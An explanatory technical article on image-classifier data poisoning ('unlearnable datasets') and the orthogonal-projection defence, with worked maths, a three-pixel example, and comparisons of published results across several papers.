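# Defending learned models against data poisoning by projecting out shortcut features

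## Poisoned training sets that teach a network the wrong feature

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data, usually to make the model fail. One kind leaves every label in a collection of images correct but changes each image too slightly for people to notice. The result is called an unlearnable dataset, because a neural network trained on it does badly on ordinary images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence that takes little computation. It fits a very simple classifier to the poisoned images, finds the directions in the data that the classifier's weights use, removes those directions from every image, and trains the real network on what remains. This projection defence almost completely undoes some poisons but has little effect on others, depending on the kind of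 pattern the poison puts into the images.

Most of the experiments share a small setup. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck, with separate photographs for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network commonly used in such tests, reaches about 95% and 71% after training on clean images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network scored 19.93% and 14.81% after training on altered versions of the images. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 poisons on CIFAR-10 and reports that, without a defence, ResNet-18 scored between 9.42% and 31.41%.

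### Who poisons and who trains

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats the alteration as sabotage. Companies collect training data from public websites and unknown users, so an attacker can plant altered images where the companies will collect them. The paper cites a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

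Huang and colleagues instead imagined someone who doesn't want a company to train a face-recognition system on their selfies, and so adds the noise before posting them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, connect that wish to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that a social media company could also alter its users' pictures before showing them, partly for the users' privacy and partly to keep its own advantage in data. Those two motives are hard to separate, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists anti-competitive use among the technique's dangers. Wang and colleagues designed their new poison for data owners, but warn that it could also be used as a denial-of-service attack on legitimate model development.

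Papers disagree about what counts as an attack and what counts as a defence, usually because they assume different motives for the poisoning, and this makes them confusing to read side by side. Tao and colleagues call the person who alters the images the attacker and the person who trains on them the defender. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reverse the terms. They treat the poison as a defence of the data and learning from it as an attack, so they call their own method an "orthogonal projection attack". *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) and Liu, Chen and Zhang's *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) follow the same convention. Wang and colleagues write from the owner's side but still call the countermeasures defences. From here on, "poisoner", a word Fowl and colleagues use, means whoever alters the training data, whether saboteur or owner. "Trainer" means whoever trains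 on the altered data and wants a model that works, and "defence" always means something the trainer does.

The poisoner cannot revise the images once they are public, so they have to withstand methods that trainers invent later. In Fowl and colleagues' set-up, the poisoner also does not know the trainer's network, its starting weights or its training routine. The trainer controls all three but, as Liu and colleagues specify, has neither the original images nor the perturbations added to them, and so cannot recover the originals by subtraction.

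### The two-level problem

Written out, the poisoner faces an optimisation problem with two levels. Let xᵢ be a training image, yᵢ its label, δᵢ the perturbation added to it, F a network with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. The poisoner wants to

choose the δᵢ to maximise the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) over clean images (x, y),

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

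The second line represents the trainer's ordinary training run on the altered images. The first line measures how the resulting network performs on clean images from the same source. The poisoner can influence the network's weights only through the images.

Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network. Fowl and colleagues explain that the poisoner would have to unroll a whole training run and differentiate through it to improve the perturbations by a single gradient step. Published poisoning methods therefore solve an easier problem. Some alternate between briefly training the network and briefly adjusting the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues freeze one network trained on clean data and perturb every image to increase that network's loss. Huang and colleagues instead adjust the noise until the loss is close to zero, so that a network training on the images has almost no error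 left to correct.

Without a limit on the perturbations the poisoner could just paint over the pictures. That limit is the budget. The usual one is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a change that Huang and colleagues take to be imperceptible. Other poisons cap the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, and at least one changes a single pixel by any amount. The size matters a good deal. When Fowl and colleagues halved their budget to 4/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the poison rose from 6.25% to 40.14%. (The lower figure is below chance because their perturbations carry features of other classes, which leads the network into consistent mistakes.)

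A class-wise poison uses one perturbation per class, so every bird in CIFAR-10 gets the same one. A sample-wise poison uses a separate perturbation for each of the 50,000 training images. Class-wise noise is quicker to make, and it was usually stronger in the tests of Huang and colleagues, where it cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 3.95%. It is also easier to undo. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022) that if a poisoned image leaks, a trainer may be able to remove the shared perturbation from every image in that class.

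Ordinary data cleaning is designed to find mislabelled examples, so it misses these poisoned images, whose labels are correct. Tao and colleagues note that the poison would remain even if experts labelled every image by hand, and that if every image is poisoned, filtering out the suspicious ones leaves nothing to train on.

Adversarial training is still the standard alternative to projection. At each step, the trainer alters every image in the current batch, within some radius ε, to raise the model's loss as much as possible, and then trains on the altered versions. Researchers devised this to harden models against tampering at test time, but Tao and colleagues proved that it also limits the damage from poison. If the poisoner changes each image by at most ε, the clean original lies within ε of its poisoned copy. The loss on the original therefore cannot exceed the worst loss within that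 radius, which adversarial training reduces. The guarantee no longer holds if ε is too small, and it becomes loose if ε is too large.

In practice, the method brought a ResNet-18 trained on a poison by Fowl and colleagues back to a recovered accuracy, meaning accuracy on clean test images after a defence, of 83.01%. Adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy when the training data isn't poisoned. Liu and colleagues measured 80.59% on clean CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, against 92.11% with ordinary training. Adversarial training also makes every step slower because it repeatedly searches for damaging alterations.

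### When part of the data stays clean

All the poisoning results so far come from training sets in which every image is altered. Real scraped data will seldom be fully poisoned, and the poison loses most of its effect when some images are clean. Liu and colleagues poisoned growing shares of CIFAR-10 with eight methods. The trained networks still reached 88.74% to 90.62% accuracy on clean test images when half of the training images were poisoned, and 70.37% to 82.47% when 90% were.

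When a training set mixes poisoned and clean images, a drop in accuracy could come from the poison or from the shortage of clean images. To tell these apart, researchers train one model on the mixture and another on the clean part alone. Huang and colleagues did this with sample-wise noise on 80% of the images. The model trained on the mixture reached 86.85% accuracy and the one trained on the clean part reached 84.30%, so the 40,000 poisoned images added about two and a half points. Liu and colleagues estimate that 45,000 images carrying their poison help less than 5,000 extra clean ones would. Poisoned images in a mixture therefore teach the network little, but they do not stop it learning from the clean ones. For older poisons, *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports similarly small gains from adding poisoned images, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026)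 finds that existing methods protect less once some of the data is clean.

Liu and colleagues also derive how much a network still learns from clean images when some of the data is poisoned. Suppose a fraction α of the data is poisoned, and the loss gradient from the poisoned images is perpendicular to the gradient g from the clean ones. Then one step with learning rate η lowers the loss on the clean images by η(1 − α)‖g‖², which is 1 − α times the reduction from training on clean images alone. Their measurements support the perpendicularity assumption better later in training than at the start. They compared gradients from clean images and from poisoned copies during training on fully poisoned sets. By the tenth pass through the data, the cosine between the two was within 0.1 of zero for all eight poisons. After the first pass, however, it was 1.000 for three of them, meaning the two gradients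 pointed the same way.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with these findings. Training on a half-poisoned mixture gives 69.68% accuracy, while training on its clean half alone gives 91.16%, which would mean that the poisoned images actively harm training. Fowl and colleagues also saw harm from half-poisoned CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by only 0.28 points.

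The effect also depends on which images are poisoned. Yu and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise to every image of a single CIFAR-10 class. The network then recognised 2.4% of clean test images from that class and 94.6% of the others. This matters to people who want to hide their own faces. When Huang and colleagues poisoned the photographs of 50 people in a face collection of more than 10,000, the trained system recognised those 50 with 16% accuracy, against 86% for everybody else. A trainer who checks only overall accuracy would miss this failure.

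### A pattern that a linear classifier can find

By 2021 there were several poisoning methods that seemed to have little in common. Huang and colleagues thought their sample-wise noise had no explicit correlation with the labels, since each image had its own noise. Yu and colleagues looked for a common property by fitting the simplest models they could to the perturbations.

A linear classifier treats an image as a list of numbers x, with 3,072 entries for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Each class k has a list of weights wₖ of the same length. The classifier multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score wₖ·x, and picks the class with the highest score. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit the weights, converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Data are linearly separable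 if a linear classifier can sort them into the right classes. Photographs of objects mostly are not, because a bird, for example, can be any colour and anywhere in the frame, so no fixed weighting of pixels picks out birds.

Yu and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 perturbations with four published attacks. Two of these, DeepConfuse and the neural tangent generalisation attack, approximate the two-level problem. The others were error-minimising noise and adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a trained network misclassify them as any wrong class (untargeted) or a chosen one (targeted). The researchers kept only the perturbations, scaled each to unit length, and gave it its image's label. They then fitted a linear model and a two-layer network only 30 units wide to this data, and recorded how much of it each model classified correctly.

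| Data | Linear model (%) | Two-layer network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial examples, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial examples, targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |

These accuracies were measured on the training data, but they are still informative because a linear model can't fit every dataset. It classified only half of the clean images correctly. The thousands of separate noise patterns on the bird images evidently have enough in common for a single weighting of pixels to identify them.

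That suggested why such different poisoning methods all work. Networks tend to learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. An earlier example is a model that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when there is no grass. If a pattern is simple enough for a linear classifier to detect, a deep network can reach a low training loss using that pattern alone, and training then does little to make it learn features such as the shape of a bird. Clean test images lack the pattern, so the network's accuracy on them collapses.

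Liu and colleagues later tested this on trained networks by adding to each clean test image a perturbation picked at random from the poisoned training set. A ResNet-18 trained on Liu and colleagues' own poison gave the label that went with the perturbation 96.36% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. For a noise hardened against adversarial training, the figure was only 17.97%, so the simple explanation does not cover every poison.

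Poisons could share linear separability without working because of it, so Yu and colleagues built one from separability alone. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, enlarged each coordinate into a square patch of pixels, and added the faint result to the images. This took under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with roughly an hour for error-minimising noise, and a ResNet-18 trained on the images reached 13.54% test accuracy. They concluded that linear separability is sufficient for a working poison. Their follow-up test weakens that claim somewhat, because noise from the same generator without the patches left test accuracy high when training included the usual random crops and flips. The pattern therefore also has to survive routine changes to the images. Separability is not necessary either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found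 an effective poison, made of fine textures, whose perturbations a logistic regression classifies with 39.58% accuracy, worse than its 53.88% on clean images.

Newer explanations are broader. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) ties the fall in accuracy to a fall in mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. Liu and colleagues argue that poison makes the deep network itself behave more like a linear model. With half the data poisoned, networks lost an extra 9.60 to 25.44 points under a very small one-step adversarial attack that exploits linear behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since a network can be fragile for other reasons, but the extra loss appeared with all eight poisons they tried.

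The separability result suggests a practical defense because the weights of a linear classifier are explicit directions in the space of images, which a trainer can remove. But Yu and colleagues fitted their models to perturbations alone, while a trainer has only the photographs with the perturbations already added. Projection can work only if a linear classifier can still detect the pattern in these combined images.

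## How the projection defence works

The trainer can run the defence with only the poisoned images and their labels, without any clean images or knowledge of how the poisoner made the perturbations.

The linear classifier substitutes for the deep network and takes less compute to train. When it learns the shortcut, its weights show directly which pixels hold the pattern. Poisoners can also use linear classifiers in place of deep networks. Liu and colleagues use them alone to make perturbations that work at least as well as earlier ones that needed a deep network.

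### Fitting the classifier

For CIFAR-10, the weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one per class, for a total of 30,720 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fit W by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of images and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They make 20 passes through CIFAR-10, or 60 through CIFAR-100 because it has more classes, and start with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1.

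The reported CIFAR-10 training schedule has a small inconsistency. The learning rate falls tenfold at pass 5 and again at pass 8, described as halfway and three-quarters of the way through training. Those fractions fit a run of ten passes better than the reported 20. If the printed schedule is right, the last 12 passes use steps a hundredth of the original size and change the weights very little.

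They found that fitting for longer was often detrimental, and suggest overfitting as a possible cause without testing it. The arithmetic of logistic regression makes this plausible. Suppose all the weights start at zero, so that the classifier gives every image a probability of 1/10 for each class. If the classes are equally large, one step on the whole dataset changes the weights for class k by

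(η/10)(x̄ₖ − x̄),

where η is the learning rate, x̄ₖ is the average image of class k and x̄ is the average of all the images. Averaging 5,000 photographs of birds leaves a blur, but a pattern that appears in every one of them comes through at full strength. A shared perturbation therefore has far more influence on the early weights than its faintness would suggest.

Fitting the weights further helps for a while. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared class averages with fitted weights for two poisons, and found that the averages still contained traces of the photographed objects while the weights isolated the perturbation. But once the classifier labels most images with confidence, those images contribute almost nothing to the next step, and the weights start to fit the peculiarities of the few images that are still difficult.

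If the poisoned images are linearly separable, training the linear classifier never converges, because scaling up the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss a little more. The algorithm is meant to run until convergence, so the trainer has to choose the number of passes instead. Larger weights do no harm in themselves, since projection uses only their directions. Any damage is more likely to come from those directions shifting to fit individual photographs.

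### Removing the directions

The columns of W usually aren't orthogonal, so the trainer can't project them out by calculating the original image's component along each column and subtracting all of these components from the image. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the plane, so projecting them out of any point in the plane should leave zero. But the point (1, 1) has components (1, 0) and (1, 1) along these vectors, and subtracting both leaves (−1, 0).

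A standard matrix factorisation, the QR decomposition, solves this. It writes W as the product QR. The ten columns of Q have length one, are perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the columns of W. R is a small triangular matrix that rebuilds the original weights from them, and the defence has no further use for it. Each image x then becomes

x′ = (I − QQᵀ)x = x − Q(Qᵀx),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. Qᵀx is a list of ten numbers that measure how far the image extends along each direction. Multiplying by Q turns those ten numbers back into an image, which the trainer subtracts. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets*, describe the step as projecting the images into the space of linear features. Taken literally, that would keep the shortcut and throw away everything else.

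The operation removes as many dimensions as there are classes. That is 10 of 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10 (0.3%) and 100 of 3,072 for CIFAR-100 (3.3%). With 100 classes of colour images 224 pixels square, the share falls below 0.1%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues consider this removal a limitation for low-resolution images and a minor matter for large ones. However, a few dimensions can hold much of an image's content. Removing ten lowered their ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by about four points.

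One of the ten directions in the span of W depends only on the initial weights, so it carries no information about the labels. Each training step of ordinary ten-class logistic regression adds to some classes' weights exactly what it subtracts from the others, so the sum of the ten columns of W keeps its starting value. Removing this direction does little harm, but the fit has only nine useful directions to capture the poison.

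The projection defence takes little computation. The trainer fits the classifier once and projects the dataset once, and the projection takes about 61,000 multiplications per image. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training of a classifier took 229 minutes, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

The matrix applies to fixed pixel positions, so a trainer who crops or flips images at random should project them first. Cropping first would shift the poison away from the positions where the classifier found it, and the projection would remove only part of it. Projected pixel values can also fall outside the range of 0 to 255. Clipping or rounding them to save ordinary image files brings back a small component along the removed directions.

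Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't state whether they project the test images. Their algorithm takes in a poisoned training set and returns a projected one, and they describe training the final network on the result. They don't mention cropping, flipping or any other augmentation in their list of settings for that network. A trainer could also project new images, since the matrix is the same for every class. Unprojected images contain components that were removed from the training data, which should matter most when the fitted weights have captured real image content.

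The more obvious remedy of subtracting each class's average image from its members fails. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it on two poisons, one made of colour blocks and one that alters a single pixel. Accuracy reached only 13.05% and 12.62%, against 87.99% and 87.94% with projection. They point out that the trainer can't make the same subtraction on test images, because their classes are unknown. The average also contains a blur of the real photographs. Subtracting it adds the negative of that blur to every image of the class, replacing the old shortcut with a new one.

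### A three-pixel example

An invented image of three pixels shows how much depends on the fitted weights. Let x = (s, n, y), where s is real signal, n is noise, and y is the poison, equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. With two classes a single weight vector w is enough, and the projection becomes

x′ = x − ((w·x)/‖w‖²)w.

Suppose the fit gives w = (0.1, 0, 1), which is nearly all poison with a trace of signal. Then w·x = 0.1s + y and ‖w‖² = 1.01, so

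x′ = (0.990s − 0.099y, n, 0.0099y − 0.099s).

Before projection, the third pixel revealed the label. Afterwards, it is −0.1 times the first pixel, so it adds no information. The first pixel is still mostly signal, with poison at a tenth of the signal's strength.

Now suppose the classifier relies equally on signal and poison, so that w = (1, 0, 1) and ‖w‖² = 2. Then

x′ = ((s − y)/2, n, (y − s)/2).

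The projection removes only half of the poison, and it also removes half of the signal. Both altered pixels contain only the difference between s and y, so no later linear operation can separate s from y.

If θ is the angle between a perturbation and the space that the trainer removes, projection leaves a fraction sin θ of the perturbation's length. The weights (0.1, 0, 1) lie about 6 degrees from the poison, so projecting them out leaves a tenth of its length. The weights (1, 0, 1) lie 45 degrees away and leave 71%. The defence therefore works well only if the linear classifier's weights point very nearly along the poison, which high accuracy does not guarantee.

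A poor fit can do more harm than leaving some poison behind. Suppose the signal s is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 80% of images, so a classifier using s alone would score 80% on clean data. After projection with w = (0.1, 0, 1), the first pixel has the same sign as s. A second linear classifier trained on these images predicts the label from that sign and scores 80%.

After projection with w = (1, 0, 1), the first pixel is zero whenever signal and label agree. It is non-zero only in the other 20% of images, where the signal points to the wrong class. The second classifier can learn only from those images, so it associates each signal with the opposite class and scores 20% on clean data. The example shows that a projection can damage the relation between real features and labels while it removes the poison, although real photographs contain many signals and will seldom produce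 such a complete reversal.

### What the projection guarantees

Every processed image x′ satisfies Qᵀx′ = 0. The fitted classifier therefore gives all the images the same scores and can no longer separate the classes. The same is true of any linear classifier whose weights are linear combinations of the fitted ones. This result is exact and doesn't depend on how the poisoner made the perturbations.

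The projection defence can remove a shortcut for linear classifiers but leave it available to nonlinear ones. For example, half the bird images might carry a faint pattern A and the other half a perpendicular pattern B of equal strength, while no other class carries either. A linear classifier that treats the halves alike will put weight on A + B. Removing that direction leaves (A − B)/2 in the birds that carried A and −(A − B)/2 in those that carried B. These remainders average to zero, so a linear classifier cannot use them to identify birds. But any image with a large component along A − B, whether positive or negative, is a bird, and even a small nonlinear network can learn that rule.

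If the fit puts more weight on A than on B, the remainders no longer cancel, and a newly trained linear classifier can find the poison again. A poisoner who computes separate noise for each image could in principle spread the shortcut over many more directions than the ten the trainer removes.

This gap led Hapuarachchi and colleagues to try nonlinear image transformations instead. They report higher accuracy than projection on 11 of 13 poisons, with relative gains between 0.65% and 234.74%. The exceptions were the single-pixel poison and one called Provably Unlearnable Examples. However, they use accuracy on a clean test set to help choose the transformations, while the projection defence needs no such set.

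### Two measures of separability

Researchers report how well a linear classifier can sort a poison's perturbations and how well it can sort the poisoned images, and the two results can differ widely. To test the perturbations, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use the test devised by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, fitting the classifier with 500 steps of the L-BFGS optimiser. A trainer can't run that test without the clean original images.

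A trainer can make the measurement on poisoned images with only what they already have. Here the classifier has to find a perturbation of at most 8 levels per pixel in photographs that may differ from one another by 100 levels or more at the same pixel. A linear classifier reaches about 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 training images, so a much higher accuracy suggests an artificial pattern. A trainer with unfamiliar data, however, won't know the clean accuracy to compare against.

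A linear classifier's accuracy on the perturbations alone can differ greatly from its accuracy on the poisoned images. The neural tangent generalisation attack computes noise from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. A linear classifier sorts these perturbations with 100% accuracy, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 31.48% on the poisoned images, well below the figure for clean images. For random noise that is the same for every image in a class, both accuracies are 100%.

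Neither measure predicts recovered accuracy on its own. Projection brought a network trained on that same neural tangent poison to 82.21%, although a linear classifier could hardly sort the images. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, both measures are 100%, yet recovered accuracy was only 65.17%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this weak result to the poisoned images not being linearly separable, but the figures in their appendix rule that out for this poison. The three-pixel example suggests another possible explanation, which is that the classifier can sort every training image correctly with weights that point only partly along the poison.

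### Related projection methods

Before anyone applied this operation to unlearnable datasets, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used it to remove information such as gender from the vectors that language systems use to represent words and texts. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear classifier that predicts gender, projects the classifier's weights out of the vectors and fits a new classifier to the result. It repeats this until a new classifier can do little better than guess. The projection defence performs one such round.

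Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repetition with a formula in *LEACE*. They proved that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average vectors. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the data as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. A single projection along logistic-regression weights generally does not make the averages equal, because those weights also reflect how much each pixel varies within a class and so do not point exactly along the differences between the averages.

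LEACE therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than the projection defence, but it is unclear whether a trainer should want it. Someone who removes gender from a text representation usually wants to predict something else, such as a profession. In a poisoned dataset, however, the shortcut predicts the same label that the network has to learn. Erasing every linear trace of that label would remove the linear part of the poison, but also the average colours and shapes that help a classifier recognise real birds and ships. Repeated projection has the same problem, because the first rounds may remove mostly poison and later rounds mostly features of the real photographs. Without clean data, the trainer has no obvious way to tell when to stop.

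*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) introduced HEX, a method for image models that adds a component designed to capture only texture. HEX projects that component's output out of the main network's output, so the prediction has to rely on other features. The designer must decide beforehand that texture is the shortcut. The projection defence instead uses the data to find the directions it removes, which suits a trainer who doesn't know what the poisoner added.

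OrthoP, from *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* by Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), is closer in form to the projection defence. It trains one network, finds the small set of input directions on which that network relies, projects them out, trains a second network on the remainder, and combines the two networks' predictions. Combining them makes sense when the first network has learned something true but narrow. On a poisoned dataset, the first network has mostly learned the poison, so the defence uses it only to find the directions to remove.

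None of these four papers tested its method on an unlearnable dataset. Ravfogel, Belrose and their colleagues worked mainly with language representations, while the two image papers studied natural or deliberately constructed shortcuts and differences between training and test data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite none of the four. These earlier papers help explain what projection can guarantee, but evidence about its effect on poisoned data must come from later tests.

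### How three groups tested the defence

Most of the accuracy figures for projection come from three papers with different set-ups.

| | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Yu, Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons on CIFAR-10 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Main networks | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 and VGG19 |
| Passes through CIFAR-10 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Augmentation with projection | None listed | Strong augmentation and CutMix | Random flips and crops |
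| Figure reported | One value | One value, from the last pass | Mean and spread of three runs |
| Projection on clean data | Yes | Yes | No |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ran smaller tests on CIFAR-100 and with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For adversarial training, they search for damaging alterations in three steps per batch, within a radius of 8/255. Yu, Wang and colleagues use the same radius but ten steps, so this rival defence differs somewhat between the papers.

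The text of the 2023 paper miscounts the poisons for which projection reached more than 80% accuracy, giving seven out of 11 when the results table lists six. The count may have mistakenly included the 90.16% accuracy for clean data, which appears in the same column.

Yu, Wang and colleagues call the method LFU and class it as a hybrid. They say projection doesn't remove all the poison, so the method also needs strong augmentation and CutMix during training. CutMix pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. The 2023 paper lists neither among its training settings, so it's hard to know whether the two groups ran the same defence. Yu, Wang and colleagues' main comparison includes only the combination, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery comes from projection.

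Two of their results also seem to come from the earlier paper. They report 82.21% for the neural tangent generalisation attack and 65.17% for sample-wise error-minimising noise, identical to the 2023 figures to the second decimal place. Separate training runs would rarely produce two such close matches. Most of their other projection figures differ from the 2023 ones, some by a wide margin, so only part of the table can count as an independent replication.

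Accuracy is reported after the last pass through the data because a network may do well partway through training and then start relying on the shortcut. With another defence, adversarial augmentation, accuracy on the single-pixel poison peaked at 72.54% but ended at 64.02%. The final figure is more realistic because a trainer without clean test images would not know when to stop.

The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues are the most useful for judging reliability. The researchers ran the published projection code with its default settings and trained every network three times from different random seeds. For projection with ResNet-18, the standard deviation ranged from 0.38 points on one poison to 8.23 on another. Differences of a few points between single-run figures in the older papers may therefore mean little.

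How well projection works can depend heavily on the network being trained. On a poison called deep hiding, projection gave a recovered accuracy of 82.67% with ResNet-18 but only 17.53% with VGG19, an older 19-layer network. The projection step doesn't involve the final network, so both should have trained on much the same projected images. Something in those images evidently still harmed VGG19's training but had little effect on ResNet-18's.

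Wang and colleagues did not test projection on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, or on clean CIFAR-10. When their recovered accuracy is lower than that of ordinary training, their table alone does not show whether leftover poison or the loss of real image content caused the gap.

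## One fixed pattern per class: colour blocks, random noise and a single pixel

Projection has its easiest task when the poisoner adds one fixed pattern to every image of a class. Call the patterns for the ten CIFAR-10 classes δ₁ to δ₁₀ and their average δ̄. A poisoned image of class k is then

x + δₖ = x + δ̄ + (δₖ − δ̄),

and only the term in brackets depends on the class. The ten differences δₖ − δ̄ add up to zero, so they span at most nine directions, and nine is also the number of useful directions that the logistic regression can supply. A trainer who removes exactly those directions leaves the same remnant of δ̄ in every image, whatever its class. The remnant carries no information about the label, so no network can use it as a shortcut, linear or not. For poisons in general, projection gives no such protection against nonlinear networks.

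In practice the trainer has to estimate the directions from poisoned photographs, so the removal is never exact. Class-wise random noise, Regions-4 and class-wise error-minimising noise use strictly fixed patterns. The colour-block poison LSP and the One-Pixel Shortcut nearly do, but their deviations from a fixed pattern affect some of the results below.

### How poisoners make the patterns

To make class-wise random noise, the poisoner randomly moves each of the 3,072 colour values in an image up or down by 8 levels, then makes the same changes to every image in the class. Regions-4 needs only 12 random choices per class. The poisoner divides the image into four squares, each 16 pixels wide, and randomly shifts each of red, green and blue up or down by 8 levels across each square.

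The colour blocks and random noise both come from *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), in which Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues varied the number of regions from one to 1,024. They expected image-recognition networks to learn patches of a single colour quickly. With four regions, a ResNet-18 finished training at 11.45% accuracy on clean test images, but with one region it finished at 74.79%. A single region allows only eight different patterns (2³), so at least two of the ten classes must share a pattern, which probably explains much of the difference. With random noise (1,024 regions), accuracy reached 66.58% during training before falling to 11.64%, whereas with four regions it peaked at 24.51%. A trainer with some clean images to check against could stop early and keep the more accurate network.

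Class-wise error-minimising noise, from Huang and colleagues, takes more work to make, because the poisoner has to train a network while adjusting the ten patterns. It also does lasting damage to a network trained on it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after every pass through the poisoned data, then refitted only its last layer on 5,000 clean images. The best of these networks reached 34.09% accuracy, slightly below the 35.97% from a network with random weights. The same refitting gave 66.79% after training on random noise. For error-minimising noise, cleaning the images before training is therefore a much better defence than repairing the network afterwards.

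Yu, Zhang and colleagues built the poison LSP (linearly separable perturbations) from random points around the corners of a cube. For CIFAR-10, each point is a five-by-five grid of numbers. The algorithm turns each number into a block eight pixels wide, then crops the result to fit the image.

Papers disagree about whether LSP is class-wise. Yu, Wang and colleagues describe its perturbations as identical within a class, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list it as sample-wise in their results but call it class-wise elsewhere. LSP is sample-wise, because its algorithm draws a new point for every image. Each class has its own random pattern of scatter, so the blocks vary together in one way on birds and in another on ships. At its usual strength, LSP still behaves much like class-wise noise, because the points scatter around a strong pattern common to the class, which remains visible in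 the average of all the class's images.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (OPS; Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) chooses one pixel position and one colour for each class and paints that pixel in all of the class's training images. It considers only the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 255, so 1,024 positions give 8,192 candidates. Each candidate's score is the average change it would make to the class's images, divided by the variance of that change. A white dot scores well, for example, where the class's images are nearly always dark. The search takes about 30 seconds, and training on the altered images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.56%.

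Position matters more than colour. Accuracy was 46.22% when Wu and colleagues fixed the pixel's position for each class but gave it random colours, and 85.34% when they fixed the colour but varied the position. Choosing both at random for each class, without the search, gave an average of 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. OPS is a good target for projection because it relies on a fixed position, and a linear classifier also ties each of its weights to a fixed position.

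Networks trained on these poisons classify images almost entirely by the added pattern. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tested this by adding the patterns to the test images. A ResNet-18 trained on Regions-4 classified 99.99% of them correctly when each carried its own class's pattern, and 0.25% when each carried the next class's. For OPS the figures were 86.33% and 0.86%. More capacity does not help, at least against OPS. The largest network that Wu and colleagues trained on it, with 146 million weights, classified only 18.04% of clean test images correctly.

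### What the linear classifier finds

The fitted weights for a class consist of one number for each colour value of each pixel, so they can be displayed as a small picture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this for clean and poisoned data. On clean CIFAR-10, the weights look like blurred versions of the objects in each class. On LSP they nearly reproduce the coloured blocks, and on OPS the altered pixel stands out. The weights for Regions-4, random noise and class-wise error-minimising noise also resemble the patterns the poisoner added. This is good evidence that the weights point in roughly the right direction, although the pictures can't distinguish an error of 5 degrees from one of 15 degrees.

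A rough calculation shows how a linear classifier can find a pattern of 8 levels in photographs that vary far more than that. If the classifier gives each of the 3,072 colour values a weight of +1 or −1 to match the sign of the random noise, the noise adds 3,072 × 8, or about 24,600, to the score of every image in the class. The photograph's contribution mostly cancels because the signs are random. If colour values typically lie 64 levels from their average, the photograph adds or subtracts about 64 × √3,072, or 3,500, which is about a seventh of what the noise adds.

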